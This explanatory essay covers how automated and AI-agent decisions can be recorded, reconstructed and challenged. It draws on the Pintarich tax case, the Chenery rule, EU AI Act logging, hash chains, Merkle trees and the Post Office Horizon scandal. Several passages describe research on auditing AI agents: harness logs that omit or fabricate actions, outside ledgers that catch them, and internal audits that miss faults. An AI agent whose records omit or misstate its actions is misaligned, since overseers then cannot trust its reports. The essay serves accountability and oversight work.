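In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Pintarich and Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, agreed by telephone that Pintarich would pay the underlying tax early the next year. According to Celantano's note of the call, the office would consider the interest in the meantime. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. On 8 December the office sent a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent him the money, and he paid on time.

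Celantano never meant to waive the interest. He keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated the letter and sent it from another location without him reading it. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive more than A$75,000. The office later demanded A$344,604.90 in interest, though in 2016 it waived part of the charge. Pintarich argued that the office had already waived nearly all of the charge in December 2014 and had no power to decide again.

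He lost by two votes to one. The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, accepted his argument that the letter, read naturally, meant the office had agreed to treat A$839,115.43 as full settlement. But they applied Finn's account and found that the mental process was missing, because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. They conceded that this might seem unfair and might leave people unable to rely on official letters, but they thought such mishaps unlikely to happen often. They also acknowledged that Finn's account might not apply to every issue, so the case does not establish that an automated output can never be a decision.

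Kerr, dissenting, wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", since government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. He proposed asking whether the agency had acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the act as a decision. He found that the letter met both tests. An official who dictates a letter and signs an incorrect version without checking it has still made a decision, and Kerr saw no difference in this case. He also distinguished an invalid decision from no decision. An agency can sometimes treat a decision as void because of a mistake, but the tax office had chosen not to argue that. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

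The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because the European judges were asking whether a person had protection against an output, and the Australian judges whether an office had used up a power. OQ wanted there to be a decision so that she could challenge it, and Pintarich so that he could hold the office to it. But only the European test relies on facts that outsiders can observe. Pintarich had no way of knowing what Celantano had concluded. Applied literally to a fully automated refusal, the majority's test would mean that an organisation makes fewer decisions the more it automates. The majority's test would help an agency if a software fault printed a million letters waiving debts, but Kerr's distinction deals with that case better, because the agency could admit that it sent the letters and argue that the mistake made them invalid.

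### Australian legislation

Australia's parliament has mostly dealt with the problem one statute at a time. Social security law has let a department's head arrange for computer programs to make decisions since 2001, as the Attorney-General's Department notes in *Use of automated decision-making by government*. By 2024 there were 46 provisions of this kind. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises that a system needs express legal authority to make decisions under legislation. Under the usual wording, the system's decision is "taken to be made" by a nominated person, such as a minister or agency head. People at least know who has to answer for the decision, even if neither that person nor anyone else considered their case.

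A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would go further by letting the scheme's chief executive use programs even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or the forming of a state of mind. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, knew of no precedent for this in Australian law and recommended that such matters generally should not be automated. The bill's wording removes the objection that defeated Pintarich by treating running a program as a way of forming a state of mind.

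Parliament has since passed the bill as the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes an amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. There is still no statute for the whole of government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill introduced in September, would create one.

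### Which reasons count

People may agree that there is a decision but disagree about which reasons it rests on. American courts review a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission said it was following principles that courts had already laid down, but the Supreme Court found that they had laid down no such principles. The Commission then defended the order by citing its own experience of reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this ground because the Commission had not acted on it.

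The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its short memorandum relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was unlawful. A judge found this explanation inadequate, and nine months after the first memorandum a new secretary wrote a second one with further policy reasons. The Supreme Court declined to consider the new reasons. As Brandes summarises the rule, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave but may not provide new ones. It has to make a new decision if it wants to rely on new reasons.

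Reasons added later are suspect because whoever writes them already knows the objection. For example, an applicant who was refused produces payslips, and the lender replies that it was worried about the applicant's short credit history anyway. The lender may have had that worry when it refused the applicant, but nobody outside the lender can tell. Brandes therefore wants the decider to write the decision record when it issues the decision.

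If a lender had to follow the American rule, it could still add detail to its original reason. If that reason was "estimated risk above our limit", the lender could later disclose that the estimate was 0.23, the limit was 0.20 and the income figure came from an old file. It could not add credit history as a separate ground. But if credit history was one of the model's inputs, the lender could present it as a detail of the estimate, which makes detail hard to distinguish from a new ground. A vaguer original reason lets a decider pass off more as elaboration later. American courts partly counter this by sending a decision back to the agency for a fuller explanation when the first is too thin to review.

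The rule binds federal agencies, not private lenders, and it doesn't guarantee a different result. After losing in *Chenery*, the Commission reconsidered, relied openly on its own experience and again ruled against the managers. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, this time reviewing reasons on which the Commission had actually acted.

### What has to stay fixed

A court can hold an organisation to its original grounds only if somebody kept them. For decisions that use a model, Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, would preserve the available data, the model version, the quantities computed from the data, the thresholds and the outcome. For the loan refusal, the lender would have to freeze:

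- the inputs, meaning the income of €1,900, where it came from, and the form in which it reached the model (perhaps as a ratio of repayments to income);
- the version of the rule, meaning the 0.20 threshold and any exceptions to it then in force;
- the version of the model, including the code that prepares the data, because the same model can return a different number if that code changes;
- the result, meaning both the estimate of 0.23 and the refusal;
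- the time at which the lender adopted the refusal, which settles which versions applied and what the lender knew.

Solozobov gives the example of a payment that gets a fraud score of 0.72 and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment later proves fraudulent, investigators need more than the score to work out whether the model scored it wrongly or the threshold was too high for payments of that type. In many companies, data scientists look after the model and business staff look after the rules, and their records may be kept for different lengths of time. Part of the grounds for a decision can then be deleted while the rest is still on file.

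A record can also be enough to repeat the calculation without being enough to judge it. The lender can rerun the model on €1,900 and get 0.23 every time, but to find the mistake, someone has to compare the €1,900 with the payslips. For the same reason, storing only a hash of the inputs, a short code computed from them, isn't enough. A hash helps with tamper-evident storage because it shows whether anyone has altered the data, but the applicant can't read an income from it.

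### Correcting a decision without overwriting it

If the lender accepts the payslips and simply replaces €1,900 with €2,400 in the file on the refusal, the file will show a refusal based on an income of €2,400, a decision nobody made. The lender can instead leave refusal 4471 as it was and add a superseding entry that cites it, identifies the wrong figure and the evidence against it, and gives the new result. Brandes points out that software teams already treat their records of design decisions this way, marking old ones as superseded instead of deleting them. A regulator who wants to know how often the lender gets incomes wrong needs both entries.

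Kerr noted that courts have a "slip rule" for inadvertent errors in their own orders, and that an order is still an order until someone corrects it. The tax office could have treated Pintarich's letter similarly, as a decision with a mistake in it. That would have meant accepting that there was a decision, but the tax office denied that there had ever been one.

An entry that supersedes an earlier decision can complicate a challenge, because there are then two decisions. Under the Australian drafting guidance, officials should consider whether people can seek review of a decision that a human substitutes for the computer's. If they can't, an agency could frustrate an appeal by replacing the decision while the appeal is under way.

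Keeping durable records can also conflict with data protection. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but they must also be able to demonstrate that they complied. OQ asked SCHUFA to erase data, and SCHUFA told the Court of Justice that it had already erased the disputed score. The Court could still answer a general question about scores, but someone trying to prove that this score was wrong would have lost the main evidence.

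A record that the lender used an income of €1,900 on 3 March stays true after the lender corrects the figure in the file it uses for future decisions, so keeping that record conflicts little with the requirement for accuracy. The limit on how long data may be kept is harder to reconcile with keeping it. While the applicant can still bring a challenge, the record serves a clear purpose, and the GDPR exempts data from erasure where someone needs it for legal claims. After that, the case for keeping a named person's finances on file is much weaker, even though a fault in a model may be discovered only when most of the individual records have gone.

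### Why a rerun may give a different answer

With an ordinary scoring model, the lender could store the inputs and versions and recalculate the 0.23 whenever someone asked. This usually doesn't work with a language model, which produces text one fragment at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects all the later ones, so two runs on the same request can produce different answers.

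Suppose a shop's automated refund agent refuses a certain request in seven runs out of ten. After a refusal, one rerun has a 0.3 chance of granting the refund, and three reruns have a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, of granting it at least once. The shop can turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most probable next token. A rerun can still give a different result, because small rounding differences in the server's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, or because the supplier may have replaced the model without changing its name.

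A rerun therefore can't prove whether the original refusal followed the shop's policy, whatever the result. But if reruns give different results, the shop is leaving the outcome partly to chance, and the customer could fairly object to that.

The shop has to store the original text, along with the instructions and documents the model received. Asking the model weeks later why it refused only produces new text, which would put the shop in the same position as the department with its second memorandum. Brandes would allow a decision record to state that nobody can re-derive the decision, and why. This helps readers who might otherwise assume that somebody could repeat the calculation.

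### Decisions spread over several agents

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. An orchestrator, the agent that delegates the parts, might have one agent look up the order, another assess the customer's photograph of a broken kettle and a third search the returns policy, and then write the refusal itself. Solozobov calls this decision diffusion. The shop now has a branching set of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs and reasoning, instead of one event with inputs and an output.

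If the photo agent reports that the customer caused the damage, the refusal may follow almost automatically. By analogy with *SCHUFA*, the report could count as a decision, because the orchestrator draws strongly on it. Under the *Pintarich* majority's test, there may be no decision at all. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by settling in advance that the refusal it adopts and sends to the customer is the decision, and that the report is one of its grounds.

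It still has to collect those grounds, which is difficult because of what Solozobov calls evidence fragmentation. Each agent keeps its own records in its own format, often only temporarily, and nothing marks them as belonging to the same refund. The logs show what the agents did, such as searching a database, but not why they were authorised to do it. That information was in prompts and working context that the system discards when the task is over. By the time the customer complains, the refusal may still be on record but not the assessment of the photograph. Responsibility is unclear too, since the orchestrator has little information about how the photo agent reached its assessment, and the photo agent had none about how the orchestrator would use it. It is also hard to find out which agent's step caused the outcome.

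Solozobov compares four types of system by how many of six kinds of evidence they produce without extra recording. Explicit-rule systems produce five, systems combining models and rules produce three, machine-learning models with human reviewers produce one, and multi-agent systems produce none. These figures are Solozobov's assessments of system designs, not measurements of working systems, and they don't cover simpler agents with fixed tools. If evidence that extra recording could recover earned half credit, multi-agent systems would score 0.17 out of 1 and explicit-rule systems 0.92.

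Under the proposed remedy, every agent would record the task it received, the policy it consulted, the limits of its authority, what it delegated and what it produced. A shared identifier would link each record to the delegating agent's record. Solozobov expects this to improve four of the six kinds of evidence, though nobody has built it yet. One of those four kinds covers overrides and the limits of each agent's authority, which the same paper first classes as unrecoverable no matter how much anyone records. The score of zero therefore partly reflects how people build these systems today and could change with a different design.

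The remedy is more limited when the agent belongs to another company. If the shop buys its photo assessments from a supplier that won't reveal how it makes them, the shop is relying on an output whose grounds it doesn't have, like the bank that refused OQ. It can keep the exact request it sent and the answer it received, and it can choose not to deny anyone a refund because of an answer the supplier won't explain.

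## What a log records and what it leaves out

An organisation that has to reconstruct an old decision usually starts with its logs, because its software writes them automatically, but the logs often contain less than people expect.

### One line in the lender's log

Boiled down to a single line, the lender's log entry for the loan refusal might read:

```
2026-03-03T10:02:12Z | credit-model 7.2 | input 9c41...e07b | score 0.23 | refuse
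```

The log line doesn't identify the applicant or refusal 4471, so someone first has to use the time to match the line to them. Even then, each field leaves something out.

| Field | What a reader can learn | What the applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the model ran | When the lender adopted the refusal, and whether anyone looked at it |
| Model version | Which model produced the score | What that model takes into account |
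| Input hash | Whether a given set of inputs is the one the model received | That the income was €1,900 |
| Score | The estimated probability of default | That the limit was 0.20 |
| "Refuse" | The outcome | Which rule led to it, and where to send the payslips |

If the input hash covered only the income in whole euros, the applicant could hash every figure from 0 to 10,000 in under a second and find that 1,900 matches. For this reason, Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashing doesn't keep easily guessed data confidential. But a real hash would probably cover the whole application in one exact format, so an applicant who had a single field wrong would get a completely different hash.

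The lender could add the income and the limit to the line. It could also edit the line after a complaint arrives, and much of the engineering work on logs is meant to make such edits visible.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function always gives the same short code for the same text, and a quite different one if a single character changes. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all the entries before it. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, the software stores this value next to the entry:

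hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The sign ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text before hashing them. The chain grows and gets checked like this:

1. The lender picks a fixed starting value, h₀.
2. When the first entry arrives, the software joins h₀ to r₁, hashes the result and stores it as h₁.
3. For the second entry, it joins h₁ to r₂ and stores the hash as h₂, and so on.
4. An auditor repeats the calculation from h₀ and compares every result with the stored value.

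Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the refusal is entry 500. If an employee changes the score from 0.23 to 0.32 to make the refusal look safer, the stored h₅₀₀ no longer matches the entry. But the employee may be able to recalculate the last 501 hashes, which takes a moment, and the altered chain will then pass the check. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the employee can also use the lender's signing key. An ombudsman who holds a copy of the original h₁₀₀₀ as a checkpoint can detect the change, because the rewritten chain will end in a different value.

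Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If a 1,000-entry log loses its last ten entries, the remaining 990 still form a valid chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) centres its study of failing systems on this weakness. Again, only a checkpoint that covers the missing entries exposes the loss.

A chain is also awkward for an applicant who wants proof that one entry is in the log. Checking entry 500 against h₁₀₀₀ means working through every later entry, and those concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, someone who holds the root can check the third entry with only three other hashes:

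1. Hash the third entry, join the result to the hash of the fourth, and hash the pair.
2. Join that to the hash covering the first two entries, and hash again.
3. Join that to the hash covering the last four entries, hash once more, and compare the result with the root.

A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, because each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The applicant sees only hashes of the other customers' entries.

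### Unaltered, complete and true

A company that calls its log tamper-proof may mean that nobody has altered the entries (integrity), that nobody has left any out (completeness), or that the entries are true. Hash chains and Merkle trees, combined with an outside checkpoint, secure only integrity. If the log records an applicant's income as €1,900 when she earns €2,400, the chain will still verify, because the hash depends only on the characters in the entry.

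Completeness is harder to judge, since a chain protects an entry only after somebody has written it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that an organisation's own records can never establish it. Their argument is about AI agents, but it works equally well for a lender that says a loan officer reviewed every refusal in March:

1. In one possible March, the lender refused 1,000 applicants, an officer reviewed every refusal, and the log lists all 1,000.
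2. In another possible March, the same things happened, but the lender also refused one more applicant without a review and left that refusal out of the log.
3. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases.
4. "True" would be wrong about the second March, and "false" would be wrong about the first.
5. So an auditor who must never be wrong has to answer "undecidable".

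Chains and signatures don't help an auditor detect omitted actions, because they verify whether or not the log is complete. The proof assumes that the organisation may omit actions but never invents any, and allowing invented actions would only make the auditor's job harder. A second record solves the problem if the organisation under audit cannot edit it and it is kept at a point that every relevant action has to pass through.

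Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says that a person approves every such email. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep a log. For one email to a press address, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in a chat window and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the permission server's log contains no permission. If that log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim. Confirming the claim would require a matching permission for every email sent that month.

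In another case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log, which passes every check, lists three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. In a third case, the permission log for the hour when an email was sent disappeared when the firm moved its storage. Zhao and colleagues don't count the email as a violation, because a permission may have existed, but they do report the lost log as a failing. This is fair to the firm. But a dispute between a lender and an applicant has to be decided for one side, and if the applicant has to prove the case, a finding of "undecidable" helps the lender that lost the log. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty.

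An experiment supports the case for a second record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a separate ledger outside an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and normally writes its log. The ledger captured every request to the model and every reply. Comparing the two records in both directions exposes entries that the harness omitted or fabricated. Zhao and colleagues report that the outside ledger caught all 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters had planted, while a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none. The ledger cannot show whether what the agent wrote was true.

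How independent the second record must be depends on who is checking it. In the email example, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the permission server. That may satisfy an auditor checking the agent's team, but it would reassure an outsider in dispute with the whole firm much less. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits on the independence of the auditor, the auditor's AI model and the evidence. In its mathematical model, an otherwise thorough internal audit that uses the same family of AI models and the provider's own logs finds nothing in the worst case. The paper derives this result from the mathematical model's assumptions, not from observing real audits.

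Refused applicants already have a second record of the decision in their refusal letters. If an ombudsman finds a letter with no matching entry in the lender's log, the log is incomplete. This check can find missing entries only for applicants who complain.

### Recording a decision before announcing it

Logs also lose entries by accident. To keep software fast, developers often let it answer before it writes the log. Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use to check requests against rules, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when that memory is full. Shaw imagines an agent that refunds $450 just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The customer has the money, but nobody can find out who authorised the refund. Two systems from 2026 prevent this by saving the record before they announce the decision.

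Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks requests to an AI system against a written policy and issues a signed receipt for every decision. It works as follows:

1. The software evaluates the request and gives the decision the next number in a sequence.
2. It writes a record that contains hashes of the request and of the exact policy text, but not the request itself.
3. It waits for the storage device to confirm that it has saved the record.
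4. It signs a receipt that identifies the request, the record and its number, and states whether the wait in step 3 took place.

A separate program gathers the records into Merkle trees and signs the roots. Anyone with a receipt can later demand the matching record, and the operator will have trouble denying that it existed.

Waiting for the disk makes decisions much slower. On an Apple M4 Pro with four threads, a typical decision took 0.14 milliseconds without the wait and 16 milliseconds with it, and the number of decisions per second fell from 27,193 to about 242. Adding threads didn't help, because the software has to number the records one at a time. Still, 242 per second is about 20 million a day, so the slowdown would hardly matter to a lender, though it could matter to a company whose agents make thousands of small decisions a second.

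Beshane acknowledges several limits. An operator who controls the signing key can keep two versions of the history and show them to different people, who would notice only if they compared what they received. A receipt also doesn't prove that the software applied the policy. The receipt goes to the program that made the request, so it would help the loan applicant only if the lender printed it on the refusal letter.

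Before an agent uses a tool, for instance to issue a refund, it must send a request to Oathpost, the system Shaw tested. Oathpost can allow the action, deny it or require a person's approval. It adds its decision to a hash chain before returning it. If it can't record the decision, it returns an error instead, and an agent on the strict setting then does nothing.

Shaw deliberately broke the system in 13 ways, such as killing the database, cutting the network and filling the disk. Each test ran five times, along with a version in which nothing failed. The gate returned a decision for 125,112 of 155,946 requests, and each decision was in the chain exactly once.

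Shaw then changed one database setting, so that the database reported entries as saved slightly before they were, and crashed it again. The database lost seven decisions over five runs, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still passed verification because the losses had only made it shorter. Shaw found the losses only because the programs making the requests had kept their own lists of the answers, which served as the second record that Zhao and colleagues recommend.

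The faults also left 287 decisions in the chain that never reached the requesting program, and another 4,548 that arrived after the two-second deadline in Oathpost's client software. An entry therefore shows only that the gate made a decision, so a customer waiting for a refund can't take "allowed" as proof that the shop sent the money.

In Shaw's tests, a single customer organisation could get about 58 decisions a second, with 99 per cent of answers arriving within half a second. Writing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load, mostly for exchanges with the database and related processing. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and built both the system and the program that checked it, so independent measurements would be useful. By default, Oathpost lets actions go ahead when the gate is down and leaves a marker that they ran without a decision, so buyers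 have to choose the strict setting to prevent this.

Oathpost's records contain the input, the result of each rule and the policy version, which is much more than the lender's single line. But the gate only ensures that a record exists, so it would let through a refusal based on the wrong income.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, an obligation that for credit scoring applies only from December 2027. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

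- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after sale;
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor how it operates.

These purposes don't include helping a person challenge a decision, although a log kept for them may still help. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watchlist. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring, so the lender could argue that its one-line entry is enough. A regulator could reply that the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

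Zhao and colleagues criticise the article for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of the gap, and an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) adds that nobody has established what an agent's records must contain for investigators to work out which step caused an outcome.

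The Act also requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Banks may have to keep them longer under financial law, but if an applicant to another kind of organisation discovers an error after eight months, the log may already have been deleted.

### Keeping records of the whole process

Even perfect logs would show only that the model received €1,900, not why the lender relied on an outdated figure. The reason may be a purchasing decision made two years earlier. Cobbe and colleagues include evidence of such decisions in what they mean by reviewable automated decision-making.

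They take the idea from English administrative law. Courts reviewing an official's decision generally ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. They ask, for example, whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and had the facts straight. A reviewer can put these questions to someone using a scoring model without understanding the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues don't propose to hold private companies to the legal standards for officials, but they think the approach suits any sector. They divide the process into four stages, each of which should leave records. For the lender, these might be:

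- commissioning, with records of why it wanted a model, what risks it foresaw and what it agreed with suppliers;
- model building, with records of which data the developers chose, how they cleaned it, and how they trained and tested the model;
- decision-making, with records of individual decisions, how staff used the scores and what happened to applicants afterwards;
- investigation, with records of audits and of what the lender disclosed to whom.

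Supplier contracts are easy to overlook. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how a system had calculated a rent subsidy because the system belonged to another company, which protected it as intellectual property. They advise buyers to secure the right to audit suppliers and demand information from them. In the loan case, the contract might show that the lender had knowingly bought old income data because it was cheap, which would make the applicant's complaint about one figure evidence about thousands of refusals.

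More records don't always make a process easier to understand. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can bury the important facts in a mass of documents, either deliberately or because it never considered what readers need, and that indiscriminate recording threatens privacy. They therefore want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the likely reader. This makes sense, but the lender has to predict who will ask questions and what they will ask about. Organisations often fail to record things because it never occurs to them that anyone will need to know, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity.

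Their framework doesn't prescribe a format for the record of a single decision, which Brandes identifies as a gap. It also doesn't solve the problem that the lender keeps its own records and could leave out an embarrassing memo as easily as a log entry. Contracts and correspondence are somewhat safer, because the other party has a copy.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office and its supplier Fujitsu had many records about the faults of Horizon, the accounting system that branches began using in 1999, but the people the Post Office accused based on Horizon's figures could not get those records. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged many of them with theft or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a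 branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

The law made these cases hard to defend. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section with effect from 2000, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* recounts. Since then, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal because it thought the old rule burdensome and believed that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data. But a fault in Horizon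 could look exactly like dishonesty by a sub-postmaster, since either would leave less cash in the till than the screen showed.

A defendant could rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that this required evidence unlikely to be available without access to the system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that sub-postmasters lacked the computing and accounting skills to locate a fault. Fujitsu kept a detailed archive of branch transactions, but the Post Office had to ask for it, and in many prosecutions it never did. Fujitsu also had a log of known errors and could tell when its own staff had intervened in a branch's accounts.

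Some of this came out in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, a civil case brought by 555 claimants. The Post Office had resisted handing over the log of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that errors in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that the early version was far from robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed most of the other convictions by statute in 2024.

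Better protection against tampering would have solved only part of the problem. A hash chain with outside checkpoints might have exposed changes that Fujitsu staff made to stored transactions, but not a false balance that the software stored exactly as it had calculated it. Fujitsu protected its archive with checksums, codes similar to hashes, but these could show only that nobody had altered the archive since its creation.

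Hardly any records survive from Capture, a program that some Post Office branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the Post Office at first had no information about Capture, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The person convicted had died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

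Reform of the presumption has been slow. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced that nine lawyers and computing experts had sent proposals to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020. The ministry did not ask the public for evidence until January 2025. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* reports that the ministry wanted to treat software output differently from general digital material, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry also worried that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both section 69 and the presumption that followed it are out of date, now that courts receive evidence from AI systems whose outputs are only probable.

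In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. A court would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot reported that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also cited the minister's account of stricter laws in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, which requires systems to pass formal tests. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without abolishing the presumption.

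Even under the old rule, Misra might still have been convicted. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution in support of Horizon, and the same witness could have satisfied a court that the computer was working properly. Misra needed records that her own expert could use to challenge that evidence. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how anyone could contest a computer's output "without having proper access to the system". New court rules could address this by requiring prosecutors to hand over error logs and records of remote changes from the start. Requiring defendants to identify a specific fault first would not solve the problem, because they need the records to find it.

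## What a decision record has to contain

Error logs would have helped Misra's expert look for faults in Horizon, but most people who challenge a decision have no expert. They need a document about their own case that they can read themselves. Brandes works out what such a document must contain from what its readers need to use it for.

### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes considers decisions that give something a status, such as "accepted" for a label in a dataset or "released" for an advertising image. People tend to read such words too broadly, taking "accepted" to mean true and "released" to mean cleared for any use. A landlord who hears that a lender "refused" someone might likewise conclude that the person doesn't pay their bills.

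Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if what it states about the decision is true and if a reader who has only the record, and the items it cites, can do four things:

- explain why the decider assigned the status;
- bound the status, meaning work out what people may rely on it for;
- re-derive the decision, or see exactly why nobody can;
- challenge it.

A record has to let its reader answer ten questions. Each is on the list because a reader who could answer only the other nine could not put the record to all four uses. The table shows the questions, the uses that depend on each, and what the lender might write about refusal 4471.

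| Question | Needed to | The lender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who was it? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The applicant asserted, by applying, that the lender should grant the loan. |
| 2. Why was the matter still open? | explain, bound | The application alone doesn't show how likely the applicant is to repay. Nobody has checked the income on file against payslips. |
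| 3. What material did the decider use? | explain, re-derive, challenge | An income of €1,900 from the lender's own file, the other inputs (listed), and an estimate of 0.23 from credit model 7.2. |
| 4. Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | The lender, under its standing policy of acting on the status its software sets. No employee reviewed the case. |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The lender refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default is above 0.20, and 0.23 is above 0.20. |
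| 6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | all four | Refused on 3 March 2026, for this application only. |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | bound | That the applicant will default, that the income on file is correct, or that a new application would fail. |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | bound, challenge | The income and the other inputs are correct. |
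| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision? | re-derive | Yes. Model 7.2 returns 0.23 for the stored inputs. |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can people challenge it? | challenge | A wrong input or a misapplied limit. Write to the appeals officer, quoting 4471 and enclosing evidence such as payslips. |

The lender's log line contained only the time, the model version, the estimate and the outcome. An applicant who receives the full record can spot the €1,900 figure within a minute and knows where to send the payslips.

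Some of the questions serve a single purpose. If the record omits what the refusal doesn't establish, a reader can easily make the landlord's mistake. If it omits whether the decision can be re-derived, a reader can't tell whether a different result from a rerun points to an error. If it includes no way to challenge the decision, the applicant can again only phone someone who can't change anything.

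The removal test shows at most that each question is necessary. Brandes doesn't claim to have proved that the ten are enough, and nobody has yet tested whether readers of such records do better than readers of ordinary ones. The result also depends on which uses one starts from. An applicant who wants to hold the lender to its reasons, as Schauer's argument allows, would need to know whether it approved anyone at 0.24, and a record of one decision can't show that. The record also contains the limit of 0.20 but no defence of it, so it would help an applicant with the wrong income on file more than one who thinks the limit is too strict.

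Brandes asks for such records only where a claim was "unsettled", meaning that neither looking at the thing nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would decide it. An ordinary event log is enough for anything else. The loan refusal looks borderline, since comparing 0.23 with 0.20 is mechanical but applicants never agreed to the 0.20 limit. In one of Brandes's own examples, software applies a fixed rule to changes in a clinical-trial registry, and Brandes counts those cases as unsettled partly because outsiders may dispute the rule. On that reading, nearly every decision about a person needs a record. That is probably for the best, because the lender saw nothing doubtful about the income on file and would have skipped the record here if it could do so whenever a case looked clear.

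### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

A lender that calls its records good could mean any of four things, and Brandes keeps them apart.

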